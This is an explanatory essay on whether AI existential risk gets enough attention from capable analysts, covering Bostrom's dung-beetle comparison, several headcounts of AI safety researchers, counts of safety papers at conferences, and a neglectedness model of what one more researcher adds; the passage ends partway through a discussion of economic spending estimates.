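# Does AI Risk Get Enough Attention from People Able to Analyse It?

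## What is the complaint, and who has made it?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe because people either lose control of AI systems or misuse them. The worst outcomes count as existential risks, meaning human extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For more than twenty years, people worried about such dangers have complained that few of those best able to analyse them do so. A philosopher, a mathematician and the head of a grant-making organisation have all made this complaint, though they did not all mean the same thing by it.

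### What the words cover

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. AI safety is the research field that tries to reduce AI risk, partly by technical work (alignment, testing, and interpretability, which means working out what goes on inside a trained model) and partly by work on policy, governance and advocacy. A safety researcher might test whether a model will deceive its operators. AI ethics is a different field, which studies harms that AI does to people and groups now, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Auditing hiring software for racial bias belongs to this field. Anyone counting the people who work on AI risk has to decide whether to include both fields.

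Published definitions do not settle that. *The AI risk repository* (2024) reviews documents that classify the risks of AI. It started from 17,288 articles, kept 43 documents, and by December 2025 had added 31 that experts recommended, for a total of 74 classifications. These differ a good deal in what they include. 7% cover risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% cover the welfare of AI systems. At the narrow end, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) covers existential risk and openly neglects many of the other safety and social issues that AI raises.

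Neglectedness is how few people and how little money a problem has relative to its size. The idea relies on diminishing returns. The first people to work on a problem do the easiest useful work, so one more person should add more to a field of ten than to a field of ten thousand. This is only a presumption, since a problem may also have few people because nobody knows how to make progress on it.

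The complaint concerns analysts, people who can judge whether an argument or a body of evidence holds up. AI risk calls for an unusual mix of them. Mathematics and machine learning (training programs on data, which is how today's AI systems are made) help explain what the systems do and what they might do later. Economists can ask whether advanced AI would speed up growth, and philosophers can ask how to reason about probabilities when there is almost no track record. Forecasters estimate when things will happen, and policy analysts work out what a government could usefully do about the risk.

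People who make the complaint often treat three separate claims as one: that too few people work on AI risk, that the ablest people work on something else, and that people with no sympathy for the arguments have not tried hard enough to break them. Each can be true while the other two are false. Ten superb researchers would make a tiny field with no talent problem, while ten thousand mediocre ones would make a large field short of talent. Everyone in either group might have joined because they already believed the conclusion, in which case the arguments would remain untested. A dozen sceptical economists and computer scientists could test those arguments in a month each and then go back to their own work, without adding anyone to the field.

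### Dung beetles and human extinction

The best-known version of the claim about numbers began in 2002, when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, remarked in *Existential Risks* that scholars had written more about the life-habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. He gave no figures then, but *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012), published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2013, included a bar chart of the number of academic papers on dung beetles, snowboarding, zinc oxalate and human extinction. The counts came from Scopus, a database of scholarly publications, as of August 2012. Dung beetles had about 900 papers and human extinction fewer than 50.

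Bostrom called it striking that these questions had received so little academic attention "compared to other topics that are less important". The weight rests on "less important", and his paper has an argument for it. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people. That allows at least $10^{16}$ future lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or $10^{-8}$, is then worth

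$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}$$

lives in expectation, a hundred million of them. The sum works only for someone who adds lives together and gives the same weight to people who do not yet exist. Bostrom states both assumptions openly, and argues that several other moral outlooks also favour preventing extinction, though with less urgency.

He wrote that the biggest existential risks cut across disciplines and do not suit ready-made research methods, and that the people who would gain most from lower risk have not been born and cannot pay for it. He blamed the shortage on these obstacles, not on laziness. In the same paper, which made the complaint about numbers famous, he also warned that new money might not help much. It could flow to minor risks that some established discipline already knows how to study, at the expense of harder subjects, including machine superintelligence (AI far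 more capable than any human).

The comparison irritated some readers. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* called it "amusingly wrong-headed", arguing that somebody will make a life's work of any topic that exists. This explains why there are papers on dung beetles, but not why there were so few on extinction.

In February 2019 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, redid the count by searching Google Scholar for work since 2018. "Dung beetle" and its plural returned 1,830 results and "human extinction" 449, a ratio of about four to one. Adding the phrases "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the second figure to 940, and adding asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180. When the writer excluded entries that were bare citations, the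 dung beetle figure fell to 1,080, below the figure for the widest version of the human extinction search. The writer then read a sample of the papers and found that the dung beetle papers were on topic, while many from the risk searches had nothing to do with risks to humanity. With the irrelevant papers removed, there were again more on dung beetles.

The other recount came from critics of Bostrom's whole approach. *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, reports that a search in March 2020 found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction. Both figures had roughly doubled since 2012, so the ratio had changed little, from just over 18:1 to 21:1. The 4:1 ratio in Google Scholar is probably due more to the database than to any real change, since Google Scholar searches the full text of documents and a Scopus search normally covers only titles, abstracts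 and keywords.

The critics' main point was that a keyword built on Bostrom's definition will miss most research on mass death. The definition covers only dangers to humanity as a whole, so a genocide does not qualify. Yet the same search found 7,166 papers on genocide, and the critics found plenty more on nuclear war, pandemics and engineered bioweapons. They have a good case here, and Bostrom had half conceded it in a footnote, which says that a great deal of academic literature bears on individual existential risks. The objection is weaker for AI. The papers on genocide may be more valuable than anything on extinction and still contain next to nothing on whether people could keep control of a superintelligent machine. Some of the critics' numbers also look unreliable. In JSTOR, a database mainly of the humanities and social sciences, they found 66,809 results for "human extinction", about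 50% more than for "genocide". That is hard to believe unless the search matched "human" and "extinction" separately.

Jehn, Engler and colleagues made a more careful count in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025). They searched the open database OpenAlex for every document that mentions "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437. They then grouped the documents by shared references, removed groups on other subjects (some medical papers, for instance, use "existential risk" about a patient's illness) and kept 1,105 for review. Output rose from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. These figures include some false positives, but a separate collection that researchers tagged by hand shows the same trend. AI was the most common hazard in the 1,105 documents, with climate change close behind.

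Jehn and colleagues state that the literature relevant to these risks is much larger than the literature that uses the two phrases. Nuclear war, for example, has been studied for decades but does not form its own group in their data. A small set of authors at a few institutes wrote many of the papers that do use the phrases. One of those institutes was Bostrom's, which closed in April 2024 after 19 years. Its parting statement, quoted in *The Misfit Prodigy*, mentioned "increasing administrative headwinds" from its faculty at Oxford.

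A keyword count measures how many authors use a phrase. The dung beetle chart is good evidence that the academic community which thinks in terms of human extinction was very small in 2012, and three later counts roughly agree with it. It is poor evidence about how many people work on a problem, because it leaves out governments, companies and people who write outside journals. AI risk had a large informal literature. Critch and Krueger acknowledged this in 2020, but also said they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. Little of the existing material, then, was in a form that a working computer scientist would use. The size of the gap also depends on the comparison chosen. The dung beetle may be an unusually popular insect to study, and a chart with sea urchins might have shown a smaller gap. Even an accurate ratio of beetle papers to extinction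 papers would not show how many papers on extinction would be enough.

### The Fields Medal remark

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) moved the complaint from numbers to talent. Chapter 15 opens with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows two things about the winner: "that he was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't". Bostrom called the remark harsh but said it hinted at a truth.

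The argument behind it concerns the value of discoveries in general. A discovery, on Bostrom's account, moves the arrival of a piece of information from a later date to an earlier one. Its value is therefore the value of having the information early, which may be far less than the value of the information. In symbols (Bostrom uses none), suppose a mathematician proves a theorem in year $t_1$ that somebody else would have proved in year $t_2$, and let $v(t)$ be the benefit per year of having the theorem. Then the mathematician's contribution is

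$$\int_{t_1}^{t_2} v(t)\,dt,$$

and everything after $t_2$ would have happened anyway. For a famous problem on which many strong people are working, the gap between the two dates may be short. A short gap can still be worth a lot if someone puts the result to use at once, or if it supports further work that is both important and urgent. Bostrom's point is that pure mathematics seldom meets that condition. The fair comparison is then between the early arrival of the theorem and whatever else the same mind could have produced in those years.

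Bostrom adds a step that is specific to AI. If superintelligent machines, or even moderately enhanced humans, are coming, they will answer the deep questions of mathematics and philosophy far better than anyone alive. Someone who cares about the answers should therefore postpone those questions and work to ensure that such successors exist and that the transition to them goes well. He softens this considerably in a footnote, saying that he does not want everyone to leave pure mathematics or philosophy and that it is probably very good that some people follow their curiosity wherever it leads. He suggests that, at the margin, some of the best minds might move to theoretical problems where a slightly earlier solution makes a difference.

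The argument holds only if safety research has a deadline, which is plausible if the danger is real. Talent must also carry over from one problem to the other, and Bostrom gives no evidence that it does. Someone who excels at problems with clear statements and checkable proofs may be only average at a problem that nobody has yet stated properly.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström expected the passage to anger his colleagues, but he defended it. In *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, Häggström (2014) found Bostrom's view "wise and balanced" on reflection. The best objection he could think of was that the value of mathematics may lie in the process of discovery, and that it may matter that ordinary humans carry it out. He rejected this, arguing that although an audience may prefer songs by humans to songs by machines, almost the only people who can enjoy the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem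 are professional mathematicians. The objection therefore comes close to asking taxpayers to fund mathematics because mathematicians like it. One reader replied that understanding mathematical structures is the whole point and that proven theorems are a by-product. Häggström agreed that progress is more than a list of theorems, but asked why it had to be made by unenhanced humans.

He also found an oddity in the argument. Two of his friends, Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund, announced a proof of Parisi's conjecture on the same day that a group of three others announced a different proof. Suppose that without either team the proof would have taken ten more years. On Bostrom's accounting, each paper is worthless, because the other proved the conjecture the same day, yet together they are worth ten years. Häggström called this strange but did not pursue it further.

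The puzzle seems to matter for assigning credit after the event, but much less for choosing what to work on, which is Bostrom's concern, because nobody knows beforehand who will succeed. If each team had an even chance of success, independent of the other, adding one of them would bring the proof forward only when it succeeded and the other failed, which happens a quarter of the time. Adding that team would still have an expected benefit of a quarter of ten years, or two and a half years. But each person's contribution is worth less when a problem is crowded, and this also applies to AI safety when several teams pursue the same result.

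A commenter on Häggström's post raised a harder objection. Research can be valued by its timing only if someone knows when the world will need the result, and usually nobody does. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices, was roughly a century old when Google's founders built their ranking of web pages on it. Proving it fifty years later would have done no harm, but a delay of two hundred years would have. Fermat's little theorem went about four centuries before its use in cryptography. The commenter added that the decisive step in both cases was posing a new question rather than settling an old one sooner. Häggström granted that the matter was horribly complex but replied that researchers have to choose their problems under uncertainty in any case. That is right, but the objection still weakens any confident ranking of one theorem above another. It leaves mostly intact the modest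 version of the complaint in Bostrom's footnote, where he asks only that a few people consider moving.

When pressed on what he wanted, Häggström denied that he or Bostrom was calling for a general push into AI research. He worried that too small a share of that research dealt with safety, and quoted his own review of the book, which said that of the many thousands of researchers working on AI, "only a tiny fraction show a serious interest in the control problem", meaning how to keep a superintelligent machine under human control. This is the claim about numbers again. Within one comment thread, the discussion had moved from the best mathematicians alive to how many ordinary AI researchers work on safety.

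### A subject without experts

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when transformative AI would arrive, by which he meant AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. His *AI Timelines* put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He then asked why, if this is so, experts do not say it. He answered that no expert consensus contradicts or supports the claims, because these topics "simply have no 'field' of experts devoted to studying them", which he called a scary fact.

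Part of Karnofsky's explanation is that the question spans several fields, and no single job or credential covers them all. Comparing an AI model with a brain requires knowledge of AI and neuroscience. Estimating the cost of training a very large system requires knowledge of AI and some skill at fitting curves to past data. Whether explosive economic growth is likely this century is a question for growth economists and economic historians, and how far earlier generations oversold AI is a question for historians. AI researchers are the obvious people to ask and have some of the relevant knowledge, but Karnofsky would not rely on them alone, because building a technology is a different activity from forecasting it. He compares this to asking solar energy companies or oil companies to forecast climate change.

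Karnofsky also doubts that forecasting transformative AI suits a university department. Political scientists study how governments and voters interact, while other people forecast elections. Academic economists study why recessions happen, while traders predict prices. Forecasting transformative AI is more like forecasting elections or prices. He acknowledges in a footnote that climate science is an exception, since it is an academic field that puts a lot of effort into forecasts. So universities can house this kind of work, and AI forecasting may have lacked an academic home in 2021 as much because the subject was new as because it involved prediction.

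Much of this matches what Bostrom had said about existential risk nine years earlier. Karnofsky added the worry about criticism. He imagines a reader who finds the discussion too "small, homogeneous and insular" and wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have critiqued one another and reached agreement. He accepts that description but argues against waiting, because a field might take decades to form and the technology might arrive sooner.

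His other reason is that the arguments had already survived some attempts to refute them. He and his colleagues first talked to AI researchers and economists, but couldn't state their own case precisely enough for anyone to refute it. So they wrote technical reports and commissioned outside experts to review most of them. Some of the reviewers disagreed on significant points, but Karnofsky says he came to believe the hypothesis more strongly. He concedes that this may prove little, because the people with devastating counterarguments might find the subject too silly to bother with, or might not have become experts yet. He therefore wants to make the hypothesis better known, since famous claims attract people who want to disprove them.

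It may work that way. But fame also attracts people who find the claim convincing and want a career in it, so a field can grow a great deal without gaining one serious opponent. Reviews that an argument's supporters pay for are useful, but they are weaker evidence than an attack by someone who wants to prove the argument wrong. The gap also affects the other two claims. If the case for AI risk has a fatal flaw that nobody has looked hard enough to find, then it does not matter that few people work on it, and the Fields medallists who stayed with pure mathematics chose sensibly. Karnofsky replies that if people ignored every hypothesis until experts agreed on it, true hypotheses would stay on the fringe along with false ones.

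## How many people work on AI risk now?

Karnofsky accepted in 2021 that the discussion was small, and estimates from around that time are consistent with this. Vox put the number of people working full time on technical AI safety at about 50 in 2020, and a presentation about 2021 put it below 100. The field has grown a lot since then. Nobody keeps a register of its members, and estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from about 1,100 people to "a few thousand". Much of the difference comes from who is counted.

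### Counting organisation by organisation

Stephen McAleese has probably made the most detailed counts, in 2022 and September 2025. He counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their week on AI safety count as one. He estimated about 400 FTEs in 2022, of which 300 were technical and 100 non-technical, and about 1,100 in 2025, of which roughly 600 were technical and 500 non-technical.

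For the second count, he searched for organisations, partly with Gemini Deep Research (a Google tool that searches the web and writes up the results), and then visited their websites. He looked at staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, and made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation. At many non-technical organisations only some of the staff work on AI safety, so for those he also had to guess the fraction.

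The technical list has 70 entries and 645 FTEs, about 620 of them at organisations still active in 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has 50. Anthropic has 40, METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own) has 31, Google DeepMind has 30 and OpenAI has 15. More than half of the entries have five people or fewer, and a few consist of a single researcher. The non-technical list has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs. The largest is the European Union's AI Office, with 50, followed by the Centre for the Governance of AI, with 40. The list also includes campaign groups such as Pause AI, with 20.

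People in the field sent corrections to the count, some upward and some downward. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out professors who work on alignment in ordinary computer science departments and engineers who split their week between alignment and other work. McAleese agreed. The researcher also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that call themselves AI safety groups. The technical list has one entry from China, a team of ten at Peking University. He put his own centre at about 18 technical FTEs, where McAleese had 10.

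Other readers found overcounting. McAleese had listed 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of them deal with the risks of very advanced AI, while the others study AI ethics, the humanities and other subjects. The commenter expected the same of other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Apart Research, a safety research group, appears twice in the technical list, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other, which McAleese acknowledged was a mistake.

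The overcounts that readers identified come to well under a hundred people. The undercount is probably larger, but it is harder to estimate because nobody has listed the missing people. About a year and a half after his first count, McAleese replied in the forum thread *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety* that he thought the number of academics had grown faster than the new organisations linked to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), and that the true figure "could be much higher".

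### Growth since 2010

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical figures for 2010 to 2025 and found that FTEs grew by 21% a year, doubling every 3.6 years. The number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year. A straight line fitted the non-technical figures well, although growth picked up around 2023. The number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance", another sign of non-technical growth, rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

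The 21% is probably too low, because the method counts too many people in the early years, which makes the growth curve too flat. McAleese knew roughly how large each organisation was in 2025 but not how large it had been earlier, so he assumed it had been the same size since its founding. His total for 2010 therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, which was founded that year. A reader who was in the field in 2015 thought the estimate of about 50 people for that year was too high and would have said 30 at most, and McAleese agreed.

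His 2022 model had let each organisation grow in a straight line from its founding to its current size, and it gave 28% a year. Comparing the two technical totals directly, 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, gives

$$\left(\frac{600}{300}\right)^{1/3} - 1 \approx 26\%$$

a year. The same sum for the whole field, from 400 to 1,100, gives about 40%. Some of that increase is not growth, since the second list includes groups that already existed in 2022 and that McAleese had missed.

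The first count gave fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, and the second gave more than 100. One reader argued that if each new count includes people the previous one missed, the latest has probably missed people too, and he suggested that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and had also changed his assumption about their early size. The new assumption would have raised the old figures even if he had missed nobody, so the reader's percentages are too high, but the added organisations are the kind of omission the reader described.

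### Safety staff at the frontier labs

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, do not say how many people they employ on safety. Olson (2026) therefore had Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, count the safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg Opinion column reprinted by Mint. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, and identified 373 people who work full time on making AI systems safe and trustworthy. They make up about 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce, which the same estimate puts at more than 11,000.

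Glass.ai defined safety broadly, counting people who align AI systems with human values, keep the systems secure, or try to stop chatbots from triggering psychosis in users. It checked staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and it included fellows (researchers on paid placements of weeks or months) and participants in bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws. Bug bounty participants are usually outsiders, so some of the 373 may not be among the 11,000 employees.

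OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic replied that the estimates were too low. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams' work and that the estimate of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not answer. None gave its own figure, although Olson had asked for one.

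The labs may well be right, because a search of public profiles cannot show how an engineer with a generic title spends the day. But the labs also benefit from this reply, and a company can describe almost any work on reliability as safety. A lab that believes an outside count is badly wrong could publish the correct number.

### Is it 40 people at Anthropic, or 119?

McAleese counts 40 people at Anthropic and Glass.ai counts 119, though the counts are dated only six months apart. Growth explains little of the difference, because at 26% a year, 40 people would have become 45 by March 2026.

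McAleese looked for teams that work full time on technical safety research or interpretability, and he judged their size partly from the research that the companies publish. An interpretability researcher whose name is on several papers would be in both his count and Glass.ai's. Someone who stops criminals from using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, or who specialises in how it affects users with mental illness, would be in Glass.ai's count but probably not in McAleese's. A safety fellow on a four-month contract adds one to a headcount but only a third of an FTE over a year. McAleese put policy staff in his non-technical list, which has entries for OpenAI and DeepMind but none for Anthropic.

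Neither count lists names, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap each of these differences explains. Some of the gap is error. One reader believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while McAleese's figure was 30, and both seem to have meant the same kind of researcher. McAleese accepted that he might have undercounted the labs, which were growing quickly, and that his method misses staff who work on safety only some of the time.

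Anthropic's own description, people "whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI", is broader than either of these and could include security engineers, lawyers and much of the policy department. The relevant number is closer to 40 for judging whether enough good researchers are studying how to control a superintelligent machine, and 119 or more for judging how much effort the company puts into preventing harm of any kind.

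The same difference affects the world total. McAleese's two lists include 105 FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together, and none at xAI. Replacing these with Glass.ai's 373 would raise his total from 1,100 to about 1,370. That is still well below 2,000, so a much higher estimate would have to include more people outside these labs.

### "A few thousand"

*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a higher estimate. It says that 1,100 may be an undercount because the figure covers only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that can compete with humans at almost all mental work). That description of the figure is not quite accurate, since McAleese's lists include the European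 AI Office and several university groups without "safety" in their names, but 1,100 may still be too low.

80,000 Hours gives no calculation for its figure. Its list of risks is also long, and includes loss of control, bioweapons, small groups using AI to seize power, and the welfare of AI systems themselves. The organisation cites the shortage of people as a reason to take up this work, so it would have a motive to quote the lowest number available. It chose a higher one, which counts somewhat in the estimate's favour. For scale, it points out that the Nature Conservancy, one environmental charity among many, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

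### Counting papers instead of people

Counting papers can pick up academics whom lists of organisations miss. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) collected the papers that ten leading conferences accepted for their main programmes from 2020 to 2025. Four cover machine learning, three language processing and three AI ethics. After dropping 54 papers without a usable abstract, they had 69,290.

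Silva and Oduro had a language model sort the papers using only their titles and abstracts. In a first pass, the model classed each paper as safety, ethics, reliability, or general machine learning. They told it to keep doubtful papers as safety or ethics, since a second pass could remove them. In the second pass, the model used longer instructions to judge how central safety or ethics was to each paper, and those that mentioned either only in passing were dropped. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

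The number of accepted papers on safety rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the increase came after 2023, with the count rising from 160 that year to 580 in 2024. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total over the same period. There were 1,213 of them in 2025, the year safety overtook ethics.

The result depends heavily on the definition of safety, as Silva and Oduro say. They told the model to look for research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They took this definition from frontier labs' safety policies and the field's research agendas, knowing it was narrower than some others. Work on making ordinary AI systems dependable went into the reliability class.

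The number of papers counted as safety research depends heavily on how safety is defined. An earlier study, *Mind the Gap!* (2026) by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, sorted papers from many of the same conferences using a broader definition that included robustness and uncertainty. Silva and Oduro's data contained 1,882 papers that the earlier study had classed as safety, but only 27.3% of them met the narrow definition. Another 31.0% were reliability, 32.1% were general machine learning and 9.6% were ethics. The two studies agreed on ethics papers 81.1% of the time.

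The definition may also produce some of the growth. The sorting rules count a paper on fooling a chatbot as safety, but a paper on fooling a narrow image classifier as reliability. Researchers moved from image classifiers to chatbots over these years, so some of them may have become safety researchers in the data without changing what they do. A rough check is to exclude safety papers about attacking, defending, constraining or testing models, which grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. The remaining papers, mostly on interpretability, still rose from about 0.4% of all accepted papers to about 2.5%. So the growth is real, though perhaps half as steep as it looks.

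Errors in the model's reading of each paper are a smaller worry. A second model repeated the first pass and made the same decision about whether to keep a paper 98% of the time. The two models agreed less often, 85% of the time, on how central safety or ethics was to a paper, and much of that agreement would have happened by chance because most papers passed this test. One of the authors then read the 34 papers in the sample on which the models disagreed at this step and agreed with the original model on 29.

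Counts that use a still broader definition and a larger collection of papers are much higher. In 2024 Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported a count by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, which drew on a database of 260 million scholarly articles. The researchers counted any article that experts would consider highly relevant to AI safety, whether or not it concerned existential risk. They found about 30,000 safety papers over five years, or 2% of all AI research. That is nearly fourteen times as many as Silva and Oduro found over six years, mostly because Silva and Oduro searched only ten conferences.

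### What the safety papers are about

In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability accounts for 34.9% of the safety papers. Red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) makes up 19.3%, and training models to behave as intended another 18.2%. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers are mainly about controlling uncooperative AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Policy and governance account for 21 papers, and strategy and forecasting for 6.

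These low numbers miss some of the people who work directly on catastrophic risk. Silva and Oduro left out journals, workshops, preprints and company reports, and a lot of the testing for dangerous capabilities appears in company reports. Policy analysts have little reason to send their work to a machine learning conference. Someone who works on interpretability may be doing it because of catastrophic risk, even if the abstract doesn't say so. Still, the figures show that only some of the year's 1,282 safety papers are about how people might lose control of AI.

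The safety papers also use a narrow range of methods. Of these papers, 93.8% rely on automated measurements, such as a model's score on a standard test. About 1% study people, 0.8% use evidence from AI systems in actual use, and 0.4% audit a system. Among ethics papers, 10.5% study people, just under 5% use evidence from systems in actual use, and just under 5% audit a system.

Silva and Oduro care most about this contrast. They argue that the field's definition of safety treats some people's harm as catastrophe and other people's as mere bias. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none names Black communities in its abstract. They concede that this is partly because their own rules classify most research on social bias as ethics. They therefore also checked the wording of each abstract, whatever its class, and found that only 3 of 254 papers about race described racial harm as a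 safety problem.

An interpretability researcher arguably has no need to mention race, but the finding on methods is harder to dismiss. AI risk depends partly on what companies, governments and users will do with powerful systems, and hardly any of these papers contain evidence about those groups. People with such evidence may publish elsewhere, but they don't account for the growth at the main conferences.

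The paper count supports the claim that lists of organisations miss many academics. McAleese's list had about 600 technical FTEs in 2025, and ten conferences accepted 1,282 safety papers that year. Those 600 people could hardly have written all of the papers, because machine learning papers usually have several authors, and many of the staff on his list test models or run programmes and seldom publish at conferences. Many of the authors must be university researchers or company engineers who would not say they work on AI risk, and who may write one safety paper and then return to something else.

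### The total, and the rest of the AI workforce

The rest of the AI workforce is far larger. CSET, the technology policy centre at Georgetown that runs the Observatory, estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. It counted only people with specialist skills who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, and excluded those who only use AI tools at work. CSET trained a program to recognise such jobs in advertisements, then estimated the number of workers from employee profiles.

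McAleese's 600 technical FTEs worldwide amount to about one for every 865 of these 519,000 American workers. That ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because most of the 519,000 build ordinary products and have little to do with the systems that cause concern. Inside the four frontier labs, about one employee in 30 works on safety, according to Glass.ai, which uses a wider definition of safety.

The evidence supports a total between about 1,000 FTEs and a few thousand. The low end counts people at listed organisations, excluding staff of broad institutes who work on other things. The high end adds unlisted academics, the labs' security and user protection teams, and perhaps a year of growth, which at 26% would turn 1,100 into nearly 1,400. A figure around 2,000 seems more likely than one near 1,000, but no published count establishes it. The number of people studying how humans could lose control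 of AI is probably well below 1,000.

None of the counts measures how good these people are. A brilliant mathematician and a new graduate on a first contract are both one FTE. McAleese came closest to the question in 2022, when he looked at how unevenly people contribute to the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. He used a rule called Lotka's law, under which the number of researchers $Y$ who have written $X$ pieces is

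$$Y = \frac{C}{X^{n}},$$

where $C$ is the number who have written exactly one. Over six months of posts he found that $C = 80$ and $n = 2.3$ fitted best. That means about 16 people with two posts, 6 with three, and very few with ten. He reasoned that if the field doubled, the number of prolific writers would double as well.

Doubling the field would double the number of capable analysts only if newcomers were as capable, on average, as the people already there. It would add fewer if the most capable people joined first, and could add more if the most capable had never heard of the field. A count of posts also doesn't measure the quality of their arguments, so even the prolific writers in McAleese's data may not be the able analysts Bostrom and Karnofsky wanted.

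## How much attention would be enough?

A field of 1,000 people could be far too small for the problem or already too large. Deciding between these requires a standard, and the most common one is what one more person would add.

### The value of one more person

People in effective altruism usually compare problems by their importance (how much good it would do to solve them), their tractability (how much of the problem extra effort would solve) and their neglectedness. 80,000 Hours uses this approach, describes the risks of advanced AI as tractable but neglected, and calls them the most pressing problems facing humanity. Multiplied together, the three terms give the value of adding one person:

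$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}} \times \frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ more people}} \times \frac{\%\text{ more people}}{\text{extra person}}$$

The last term depends only on the size of the field. One more person is an increase of 0.25% in a field of 400 and of 0.09% in a field of 1,100. The middle term is harder to estimate, and a common shortcut is to assume that it is constant, so every doubling of the field brings the same amount of progress. Total benefit then grows with the logarithm of the number of workers, $B(n) = k \ln n$, and one more worker adds about $k/n$, where $k$ combines importance and tractability.

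McAleese's counts put the field at about 400 FTEs in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. If $k$ stayed the same, the value of one more person in 2025 was

$$\frac{k/1100}{k/400} = \frac{400}{1100} \approx 36\%$$

of what it had been in 2022, a fall of about 64%. To keep one more person as valuable as before, $k$ would have to be 2.75 times as large, which means that the risk, or the chance of reducing it, must have grown.

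A fall of 64% does not mean the field is now big enough. Let $c$ be the good that the same person would do in some other job. The field should grow until $k/n = c$, so its right size is $k/c$. Anyone who thought in 2022 that the right size was 4,000 should still want another 2,900 people, and anyone who thought it was 600 should now want 500 people to leave. Nobody has measured $k$, so we can use the formula to work out how fast the case for more people weakens as the field grows, but not the size at which it should stop growing.

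There is some evidence that $k$ has risen. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asks researchers who publish at the main AI conferences how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey. If $k$ is proportional to that probability, it has doubled, and one more person is worth only about 27% less than in 2022. This takes the survey at face value, and the dates do not quite match. The researchers' median estimate of when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people also moved, from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2042 in the 2024 one. An earlier date makes the work more urgent but leaves a new student fewer years to do it.

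The logarithm is probably wrong for very small and very large fields. A tiny field may lack supervisors, reviewers and shared tools, so the fiftieth person can add more than the fifth. In a huge field, the formula's benefit keeps growing without limit, although research can't remove more than the whole risk. Even in a medium-sized field, another junior researcher may add much less than $k/n$, because there are too few supervisors or because the work needs models that only the labs have. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so doubling the staff won't halve the time it takes.

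The formula also treats everyone as equally able, which makes it a poor fit for a complaint about the most able people. One person who could show that a popular line of safety research cannot work might contribute more than a hundred people pursuing it.

### What the risk would justify spending

Bostrom's estimate of the value of preventing extinction relied on future lives, but economists can make a case for spending on AI risk without them. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They add that an argument resting on the far future would justify too much, including extreme sacrifices by people alive now, and that a democratic government cannot act on it.

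Stanford economist Charles Jones works out a budget in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. His main argument uses the value of about $10 million per life that American agencies use when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

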